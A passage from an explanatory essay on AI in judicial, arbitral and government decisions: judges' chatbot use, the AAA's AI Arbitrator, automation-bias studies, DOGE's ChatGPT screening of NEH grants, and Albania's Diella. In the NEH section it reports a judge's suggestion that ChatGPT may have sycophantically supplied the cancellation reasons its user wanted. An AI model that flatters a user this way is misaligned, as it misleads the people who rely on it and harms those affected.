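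Opperman found a similar distinction in guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Judges there may generally use AI to summarise, research and edit if they check the output and remain responsible for the judgment. Her best-known example was Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after it summarised an area of law for him. She found no reported case in those countries in which a judge had expressly let AI determine the outcome.

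Massimo Orlando, president of the Cagliari appeal court, told L'Unione Sarda that AI works like a human assistant, only much faster and more efficiently, and that judges must examine its work as critically as they would a person's. A good argument for this view is that if a judge may ask a young lawyer to write a first draft, it's hard to see why asking a chatbot should void her judgment. Either draft can contain legal errors or be persuasive enough that a tired judge signs it without thinking it through.

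But if a good clerk is told to write reasons for making the builder repay and finds that the contract supports the builder, she can tell the judge that the reasons don't work. Writing the reasons therefore still partly tests the decision. A chatbot can raise objections too, but a judge who asks it only for a polished paragraph will often get one without an objection. A court also employs its clerks and can discipline them for revealing a deliberation. If a judge pastes the file into a commercial service, what happens to the file depends on the company's terms.

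Speed also matters, because a clerk who takes three days over a draft gives the judge time to think about the case, and a few clerks can write only so many drafts. A chatbot can draft judgments for every case on the day's list in a morning. The judge may be responsible for all of them, but she cannot have given each one much thought.

### When every citation is right

Fake citations in a decision show that its author didn't check the sources, and they make it likely that a chatbot helped, but they are poor evidence of whether the chatbot chose the outcome. A judge could hand over an entire case to a chatbot and go undetected because a clerk checked the references, while a judge who thought hard about the case could be caught after carelessly asking a chatbot for two precedents.

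Better models will make it harder for courts to discover that a judge delegated a decision. Suppose judges hand 1,000 whole cases to a chatbot, 5% of its drafts cite an invented case, and the losing side always notices. Courts could then discover 50 of the delegations. If a better model invents cases in only 0.5% of its drafts, they could discover only five, although the chatbot still decided all 1,000 cases. GPT-5's perfect score on the choice-of-law problem suggests that some drafts already contain no legal errors.

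The argument that an accurate draft harms nobody has real force for someone waiting two years for a deposit, who gets a correct result and perhaps gets it sooner. It is less convincing where the law leaves room for judgement, because a draft can be free of errors and still reflect a choice the judge never made. It also wouldn't satisfy parties who picked an arbitrator from a list of ten because of what they knew about him.

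Courts could rely on better evidence than citations. Before opening a chatbot, a judge could write a note of her provisional conclusion and main reasons, and she could keep the conversation afterwards. If she wrote "repay, because the work never started" in the note and gave the same conclusion and reason at greater length in the judgment, it would be hard to accuse her of delegating the decision. The note would not be conclusive, because a judge could write it after the fact, and honest judges sometimes change their minds.

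### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that help courts decide cases but does not ban them. Point 8(a) of its Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help judicial authorities, or people acting for them, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. Systems for similar use in arbitration and other alternatives to court also count. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt from this classification, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support a judge's decision-making, but the final decision must remain human.

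Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, make human oversight possible and build in automatic logs. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the systems listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

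Logs could help with drafts that leave no other trace, since they might record what a judge asked and when. But the Act classifies systems largely by their providers' intended purpose, so it is less clear how far the rule applies to a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot, as the one in Oristano apparently did. Someone would also need permission to read the logs, which would record part of a judge's deliberations. Courts keep deliberations secret because the decision should be the judge's own, which is also the reason Sheehan gave for forbidding delegation.

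## An arbitration service in which AI drafts the award

Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that runs private arbitrations, has offered a service called the AI Arbitrator. Both sides agree to an AI draft before the case begins, unlike the two sides in the Quebec case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, who had never agreed to let a chatbot write their arbitrator's reasons. The AI analyses the dispute and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if she thinks she should, and signs. The signed award normally binds both parties.

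The American Arbitration Association at first limited the service to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without hearing witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service now also takes commercial disputes of the same kind, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*.

### One claim from filing to award

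Suppose a roofing firm found and replaced rotten boards under an old roof, and now wants $40,000 from the main contractor for the extra work. Their contract allowed payment for extras only with a signed order. The roofer never got one, but the contractor's site manager had texted "go ahead". Someone has to decide whether the text was enough and, if it wasn't, whether the contractor may keep the new boards without paying for them.

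The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out most of what happens next. The roofer files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to agree. If it does, the roofer sends its arguments and evidence, the contractor answers and the roofer replies, with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises what each side has sent, and each side can correct the summary. If the AI has taken the text message to be about scaffolding, the roofer can correct that here.

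The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. She must disclose any connection with the parties, and the association replaces her if either party objects on grounds such as bias. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the next steps. The AI summarises the whole case and the parties comment. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The AI then writes that analysis and drafts an award with brief reasons, any damages and a division of the costs.

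People can change the result at these points:

| Stage | Who can step in | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The party facing the claim | Refuse the service |
| Submissions | Each party | Choose the arguments and evidence, and correct the AI's summaries of them |
| Appointment | Either party | Object to the human arbitrator |
| Case summary | Both parties | Comment on it for the arbitrator |
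| Issues and analysis | The arbitrator | Edit the AI's summaries of the issues and comment on its analysis |
| Draft award | The arbitrator | Approve, edit or rewrite any part |
| After the award | The arbitrator, if a party asks | Correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors |

Until the award goes out, the parties can also settle, or agree to take the case off the platform.

The parties' powers mostly concern the record. The American Arbitration Association confirms that they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI reasons that a text message can never replace a signed order, only the arbitrator can notice. The parties can have the arbitrator removed, but they can't replace the AI, and the AI chooses the successor. The rules don't say how it chooses, which is an odd gap because the arbitrator's main job is to check the AI's work.

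### The association's own figures

The association trained the system on awards from its own construction cases, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The system may therefore have learned any habit the association's arbitrators share, such as reading signed-order clauses strictly. In her presentation *Practical Exposure to AI*, the association's technology chief, Didia (2026), says that the association evaluated the system against completed cases before launch, and that the benchmark was parity with humans, "not theoretical perfection". Her slides give no score. A match with an old award would show agreement with the arbitrator who wrote it, much as Delphi's score showed agreement with crowdworkers, and it would mean little if that award had been among the training examples.

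The association's claims about savings are its own estimates and are hard to check. Three weeks before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported that "early testing" showed cases ending 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The service's current page gives almost the same figures and calls them "early results", without saying how many cases they come from. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by another law firm, reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026. The original figures therefore can't have come from cases completed under the service, and the current page doesn't indicate that the savings have been measured again.

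The association gave a different estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, saying that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. That is about twice the other claim. The rules also allow cases to take longer than this estimate. If the response, the three submissions and the award each take all the time allowed, the case between the roofer and the contractor lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the days for their feedback. The estimate could still be right if parties file early or the association counts from a later date.

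### Consent as a source of authority

Two firms in a dispute are free to let a retired builder decide who pays, or to toss a coin. There seems to be no reason they shouldn't also be free to choose an award drafted by AI and signed by a human. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", is easy to answer here because both sides agreed to the process. The argument holds even if the AI is no more accurate than an ordinary arbitrator. With $40,000 at stake, the roofer may sensibly prefer a slightly less reliable decision in nine weeks to a better one that costs half the claim in lawyers' fees.

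The parties' agreement also helps with the legal problem that undid the Quebec award. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* shows that several arbitration bodies, including the AAA itself, have guidelines that forbid arbitrators to delegate their judgement to AI. It traces the rule partly to the New York Convention, under which a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. Users of this service agree to a procedure that includes both an AI draft and a human review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would still depart from the agreement.

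Consent covers only what people understood when they gave it, and the American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role in two ways. Under its rules, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case". Its website says that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own" and acts mainly as a tool for analysis and summary. Both statements can be true, since a preliminary decision isn't final, but a firm that reads only the website may expect the human arbitrator to decide the case without an AI draft. The consent clause has also changed. In the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), it described the human's job as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision, and the February 2026 version added "revising as needed".

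The argument weakens when one side writes the contract. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and signs the builder's printed form, which names the AI Arbitrator in a clause on page nine. She may have legally agreed, but she didn't choose this decision-maker the way the roofer did. Mayer Brown reports that an AAA representative said in a webinar that "no one can force you to do it". The current rules largely support this, because an ordinary clause naming the AAA isn't enough to send a dispute to the AI Arbitrator, and the party facing the claim can decline. However, Quinn Emanuel says that parties can also agree to it in advance, and the rules don't specify whether someone who signed such a clause can still refuse once there is a dispute.

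This will matter more if the service eventually expands into consumer and employment law, as Bloomberg Government reports the association expects. In those fields, one side usually writes the terms and the other needs the job or the phone contract. Companies have put arbitration clauses into such contracts for decades. An AI that drafts every award may add to the existing unfairness, because a company with hundreds of cases can learn how the system tends to treat an argument, while an employee will probably use it once.

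The association could protect consumers and employees by accepting their consent only after a dispute has begun, when they know what is at stake and can compare the alternatives. The drawback is that people already in a dispute seldom agree about procedure, and whichever side gains from delay will refuse. No award had appeared by March, which Quinn Emanuel attributes partly to the need for both sides to agree. For two construction firms with lawyers, a clause agreed in advance seems fair enough.

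### Can a reviewer still decide?

The association answers most worries about the AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and criticized them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and, when they do overrule it, often choose the wrong cases. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and lets the agency that adopted the system blame the person overseeing it.

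Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice. He was writing about governments, whose citizens can't opt out, so his demand for public justification applies less to two firms that chose their procedure. His first argument, though, applies to anyone who reviews a machine's work.

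Two experiments with language models support it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower, which is serious but far less than if the doctors had copied every error.

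Qazi's trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing a correct answer rather than from trusting a wrong one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues included such a group in an earlier experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

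Neither group resembles an arbitrator reviewing an award with her name on it, and companies have since replaced both models. Better models make fewer errors, but reviewers find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. If one draft in fifty reaches the wrong result and an arbitrator reviews one draft a month, she will see a wrong one about once every four years.

The arbitrator has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. If half of the $2,500 went to her and she charged $400 an hour, she could spend about three hours on the case, enough to read a short file properly but not a long one. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly she must review the submissions and the draft. The association's general guidance for arbitrators who use AI does require them to check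 AI output against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026).

The service has some safeguards that Green's examples often lacked. Two opposed parties, each with money at stake, correct the AI's account of the facts before anyone decides, and the arbitrator sees the issues before she sees a proposed result. Writing down her provisional conclusion before the AI drafts anything would further protect her against automation bias, as it would a judge who uses a chatbot.

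Another option is to show both parties the draft and let them respond to it. The roofer would spot a bad argument about text messages faster than anyone. But the parties would probably argue the whole case again, which would use up much of the saving. A party that won in the draft but lost in the award would also feel cheated.

Outsiders can't currently tell how much the reviewers do. Didia's slides mention ongoing review through human edits, so the association could publish how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded. A low figure could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive. Mock cases with planted errors, like those in Qazi's trial, would help show which is true.

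Publishing such results would also answer Green's second argument, about blame. The association says that the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible" for catching the AI's mistakes. Under its rules, though, neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything connected with the arbitration, and the parties promise not to call either to testify. Ordinary arbitrators have similar protection, and they need it because losers would otherwise sue them. But they write their own reasons, whereas here the roofer may lose without learning whether the arbitrator questioned the AI's draft.

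### Forecasting an award before filing

In March 2026 the association introduced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a dispute. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), it uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, but only one party takes part and the result is not binding. That party submits both sides' arguments and can confirm or adjust the issues the AI identifies (American Arbitration Association, *Resolution Simulator*). The party can then use the simulated decision to plan its case or decide whether to settle.

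The Simulator gives a complete verdict that no arbitrator has reviewed, yet it is much closer to an aid than the AI Arbitrator is, because the user can ignore the verdict. The AI Arbitrator's rules allow a middle option, in which the parties agree at the start that the human arbitrator's award will be only advisory. A roofer with no lawyer on staff could learn from the Simulator that his claim is weak before he spends $2,500 on it. But the forecast has the same weakness as a chatbot's verdict on an absent boyfriend, because the roofer writes the contractor's side of the argument. He may not know that the site manager sent a second text an hour later telling the crew to stop.

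Because the two products share their reasoning, the Simulator forecasts the AI's draft at least as much as the award, and it will be most accurate if reviewers rarely change the draft. A contractor with dozens of disputes a year could try several versions of its argument in the Simulator and file the one that does best. The roofer could do the same, but with a single claim he has less reason to learn how.

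## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for historical research, museum exhibits, archives and similar work. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and institutions lost grants that the agency had already awarded them, worth over $100 million in total. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump had set up that January, chose which grants to cancel. They used ChatGPT to help find projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose name for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. Unlike firms that sign up for the AI Arbitrator, the scholars and museums who lost funding had not agreed to any use of AI.

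Some of the grantees sued, in the case now called *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after Judge Colleen McMahon ordered it to. She ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon 2026), she reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

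### From a description to a cancellation

A proposal to the agency normally goes to outside experts, then to staff, then to a council that includes 26 private citizens, and finally to the chair. The agency hardly ever cancelled grants. One senior official, Adam Wolfson, could recall only a couple of cases in about two decades, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had ever reviewed a humanities project, and neither had worked in government before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions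 for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, points out that he did not search for "white" or "heterosexual".

Fox then turned to the grants staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He wanted a yes or no followed by a brief reason, in under 120 characters, or about twenty words. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

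One description came from the Historic Albany Foundation, which wanted to restore the oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period in Albany, New York. ChatGPT linked the project to DEI on the grounds that it would preserve and celebrate the architecture and culture of that period. Fox copied such answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman.

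McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later described that statement as a tactic to speed things up.

Fox sent the cancellation letters himself, with McDonald's typed signature. One version said the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The foundation therefore had no chance to reply that Dutch settlers in colonial Albany were hardly a marginalised group, a point McMahon later made.

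### How much depended on ChatGPT's answer

The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) says DOGE used ChatGPT "to decide grant cuts". That description fits some grants better than others. According to McMahon, DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden. It had labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants, about 72%, as DEI. The lists combined staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, so this figure doesn't show how many ChatGPT flagged on its own.

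The other 420 or so grants lost their funding without a DEI label. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible after the Biden years. A "yes" from ChatGPT therefore mattered far more than a "no". Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, and even without the label, fewer than one in ten of roughly 460 grants survived.

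For many projects, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. Fox likewise said he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. The reasons still had an effect, because a spreadsheet with an explanation beside every title looks like the result of a review. McDonald tried to argue from those explanations without knowing where they came from.

### The choice nobody at DOGE made

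To cancel a grant because it relates to DEI, someone has to choose the political aim, decide what counts as DEI, and judge whether a particular project fits. Trump's orders set the aim, and Fox and Cavanaugh decided that a "yes" should lead to cancellation. ChatGPT judged the individual projects, which required some idea of what DEI meant. Fox hadn't given it a definition, so its answers also settled what counted as DEI.

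The opinion contains at least three possible meanings. A dictionary it cites defines DEI as values and policies for treating people in a group fairly and inclusively. McMahon herself adopted another court's description, that DEI conveys the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. Fox, asked how he had decided what was a minority, answered that it was anything focused on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". These meanings give different results for three projects that ChatGPT flagged:

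| Meaning of DEI | Film about a massacre of Black Americans | Restoring the Dutch house in Albany | History of how plastics firms changed city building codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies for fair and inclusive treatment | No | No | No |
| The view that excluding disadvantaged groups is undesirable | Arguably | No | No |
| Any focus on an ethnicity, culture or gender | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

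The plastics answer is wrong under all three meanings, and a better model might well have avoided it. No improvement could settle the question about the film on the Colfax Massacre, an attack during the Reconstruction period after the Civil War. People who agree on every fact about the film can disagree about whether making it promotes a cause or simply records history. Fox thought the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", while McDonald thought it wasn't. They served the same administration and were applying the same presidential order, so the order evidently left the question open. Whoever answers it is making a political decision about how much American history the government may stop funding as DEI.

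Fox's wording also pushed the answers towards "yes", because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or identity. He told ChatGPT to respond "factually", even though the category was disputed, and the format left little room to say that the answer depended on the definition. Without a fixed definition, the category's meaning could change from one row of the spreadsheet to the next. A series of talks on Chinese American veterans got a "yes" because it would recognise their contributions, while a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature got a "no" because it focused on veterans.

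A single word may sometimes have been enough for ChatGPT to flag a project. It flagged a whaling museum's new pavilion because the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. Applicants had good reason to write this way, because Congress told the agency, in the law that created it, to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority, rural and tribal communities. A search for any connection to diversity was therefore bound to catch projects that were doing what Congress had asked for.

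McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. Chatbots can be sycophantic, but her only evidence of sycophancy here was the poor quality of the reasons. The words "at all" in the prompt could explain many of the positive answers without it.

Fox could have left the political judgement to people by writing a definition first. He might have asked, for example, whether a project's main purpose was to change how institutions recruit or treat people by race or sex. ChatGPT would still have needed to interpret "main purpose", and some answers would have been wrong. But McDonald could have objected to the definition before anyone applied it, and the Albany house would plainly have fallen outside it. Writing a definition wouldn't have been unusual, since Trump's order against "gender ideology",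 issued the same day as his DEI order, defined that term.

### Why the cancellations were unlawful

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress had given that power to the agency's chair, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

The second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government may choose its own message, but these grants funded the speech of scholars and museums. McMahon held that officials could not withdraw the money because they disliked the views they saw in a project or associated it with the previous administration.

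Her third ground was the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had treated race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel grants. Fox had defended flagging a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust by saying that it focused on Jewish cultures and women's voices.

The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out an elected president's policies, reward merit and cut waste. It also argued that it did not have to subsidise every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decision. The argument about elections has some force, since voters who choose a new government can expect it to fund different things. McMahon accepted that an administration may set new priorities for future grants within the limits of the Constitution and the law that created the agency. The claim about merit is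 much weaker, because nobody at DOGE had read the applications or compared the quality of the projects. McDonald's claim to have been the "final decider" is hard to reconcile with his email, and he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

The judgment permanently bars the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) adds that the government may not spend the money on anything else. But in her reasoning McMahon distinguished undoing the cancellations from ordering payment, and noted that grantees might have to sue for payment in a different court. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*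 (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have also pursued their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with argument set for 29 May 2026. That appeal concerns claims McMahon dismissed in 2025.

None of the three grounds depended on ChatGPT making mistakes. A flawless classifier would only have made DOGE more efficient at finding views it disfavoured. The quality of the review would have been central to another of the plaintiffs' claims, that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary. McMahon did not decide that claim because the plaintiffs had already won on the others. Her ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an official with the proper authority may use a chatbot to apply a lawful test.

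### Blaming the tool

The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing rather than its own. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared the government's suggestion to the excuse used by Flip Wilson's comedy character Geraldine Jones, who said that the devil had made her do it.

She attributed ChatGPT's answers to the government mostly because the government controlled the process. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question, made a connection to DEI the test, and then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had decided to keep after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. She held that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own for constitutional purposes.

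This makes it hard for an official to blame a tool. An official who checked an answer and agreed with it made the judgement himself, and one who didn't check chose to act on an answer he hadn't examined. Fox weakened the excuse further by agreeing under oath with several of the answers he was asked about, including the one on the Colfax film. Buying a system that nobody understands wouldn't help an agency either, since Fox's ignorance of what ChatGPT meant by DEI counted against the government.

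The rule also avoids a problem faced by courts reviewing judges' use of chatbots. In Quebec, the outcome depended on whether the arbitrator had delegated his reasoning to AI, which is difficult to prove. McMahon didn't have to work out how much of the thinking was Fox's and how much was ChatGPT's, because the government was responsible for both.

The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the government is answerable as an institution, but the ruling doesn't make either man pay for the research that stopped. One plaintiff, the philosopher Katalin Balog, had taken leave from teaching as a condition of her grant and lost the rest of the money partway through the year.

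### Sorting files with a model

Language models could still be useful for work like this. A person who spent an hour on each of 1,400 grants would need 35 working weeks. A model could read the complete applications, apply one written definition to all of them, and quote the passage that supports each answer so that an official could check it. Fox's list of search words included "equality" and "citizenship", so it would match both a project about citizenship in ancient Rome and a campaign for immigrants' rights, which a model could usually distinguish.

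Such a system works best when the test is lawful and has a clear answer. For instance, recipients of these grants must report how they spent the money. Suppose that 40 of 1,400 recipients have misspent it, and that a model flags 36 of them along with 68 (5%) of the honest ones. An official then has 104 files to read instead of 1,400. If she reads them carefully, she finds the 36 real cases, misses the four that the model didn't flag, and lets the 68 honest recipients keep their grants. If she cancels every flagged grant, about two-thirds of the people who lose their grants have done nothing wrong.

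The benefit therefore depends on the official reading the files, and people who check a machine's work often defer to it. DOGE had an unusually good safeguard against this, because NEH staff had already marked the grants in Fox's second review as "not applicable". Every "yes" from ChatGPT contradicted someone who knew the agency's work, which was a reason to open the application and find out who was right. Fox instead used these disagreements to add more grants to the list.

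## Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but it has not yet made the decisions the title suggests. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025 as his minister for public procurement, the government's buying of roads, medicines and other goods and services from private firms. The system is called Diella, which means "sun", and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress.

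Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders* reports that Rama wanted Diella to gradually replace the ministries in managing and awarding all state contracts. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which would process data and supply quick answers. He has continued to describe AI's role in both ways. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* quotes him on "putting the entire procurement process into the hands of artificial intelligence". The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government press office's November 2026 summary of his latest plan, says that technology will support every step but humans will still make the decisions.

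Both descriptions could be accurate if a person signs an award that software has prepared. However, under Rama's plan, AI helps draft the technical specifications, calculate the maximum price, and review and evaluate the bids. An official then receives a ranked list and makes the final decision, as the human reviewer does in the AI Arbitrator. But the official may have little time or reason to depart from the list.

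### What Diella has done so far

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people obtain official documents. It had helped issue about 36,600 documents by the time Rama made it a minister, according to Particle.news. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* puts the total at more than 160,000 by November 2026, with over three million interactions. None of this work involves choosing between bidders.

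Fourteen months after the announcement, the procurement system was still a plan, and people were running Albania's tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for public contracts. Rama said at a press conference in spring 2026 that experts had written 450 pages of specifications for the system, that the World Bank had raised no objection, and that building could start, according to the Albanian Government's transcript. On 17 November he again said that the government was ready to start building.

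The government appears to be aiming to change this in autumn 2027, though reports have differed. In July 2026, Rama expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). On 7 October, the Abc News headline *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* had the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promising a start "within autumn", which sounds like 2026. But the government's own account of her plans, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, specifies autumn 2027. That date fits Rama's July timetable if the first use is a test. It may still be optimistic, since in 24 Orë's *Rama* the prime minister calls procurement run entirely by AI a dream of his and admits that it is complicated.

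Kokonozi (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. Rama said Gjoni would focus on particular procurement processes, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*.

### A title without the powers

MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Prime Minister Rama called Diella "constitutional" and the opposition Democratic Party called it "unconstitutional". Albania's constitution allows only someone eligible for election to parliament to become a minister, which rules out software. President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". On the most natural reading, Diella is a minister in name only, and Rama is accountable for it as his own project.

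Albanian law already covers part of the plan. *Ligj nr. 16 dt. 8.2.2024* (2024) provides for a "virtual file" on each bidder, which the electronic procurement system assembles partly from other official databases. This gives software a role in collecting a firm's documents, which is a much smaller power than choosing the winner.

Rama moved tenders from the ministries, as he had promised, to the Central Purchasing Operator, a public body with a human director and staff. It also has six months of technical help from UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement agency. People at the Operator, or at the agencies and local councils that still buy for themselves, run the tenders and sign the results. By Rama's account, ministers no longer have any connection with tenders, so a procurement minister, human or AI, would have little to do.

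### The investigation of the agency that built it

The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, runs the state's digital systems and built Diella. Within months of the announcement, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest. El País reports that the prosecutors also brought cases against six other people, including three businessmen and a deputy police director. The allegations range from rigging public tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender.

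These are accusations, and El País reports no convictions. The allegations it describes concern the agency's contracts, not tampering with Diella. They still matter to the argument over an AI minister because the officials accused of rigging tenders led the agency that built the system meant to prevent rigging. Rama has since divided AKSHI's work between the agency and a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions. He wants the company to recruit the best technologists by paying more than any private firm.

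### "A country of cousins"

Rama defends the AI minister by calling Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and fair dealing is hard. He says technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. An official choosing between her cousin's firm and a stranger's faces pressure that software does not, and she may have to live in the same town as the loser.

Part of the plan would help without requiring delicate judgement. A firm bidding for a contract must prove, for example, that it has paid its taxes. A firm that supplies its own tax certificate can forge it, and an official can lose a rival's copy. Rama wants the system to fetch such records directly from more than 40 public registries, which would remove this common opportunity for fraud because neither firms nor officials would handle the documents.

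Evaluating bids is different, because somebody has to decide what makes one bid better than another. Suppose two firms bid to build a road. The lower price earns 100 points, and the higher price earns proportionally fewer. Each firm also earns ten points for every similar road it has built.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €8 million | €10 million |
| Similar roads built | 4 | 10 |
| Points for price | 100 | 80 |
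| Points for experience | 40 | 100 |
| Total if price counts for 80% | 88 | 84 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 82 | 86 |

The software scores both firms impartially under either weighting. But firm A wins whenever price counts for more than 75%, and firm B wins whenever it counts for less. Anyone who can set the weight on price after learning what the firms are likely to offer can choose the winner without altering a bid. A requirement that bidders have built at least six similar roads would be even more effective, since it would exclude firm A before scoring began.

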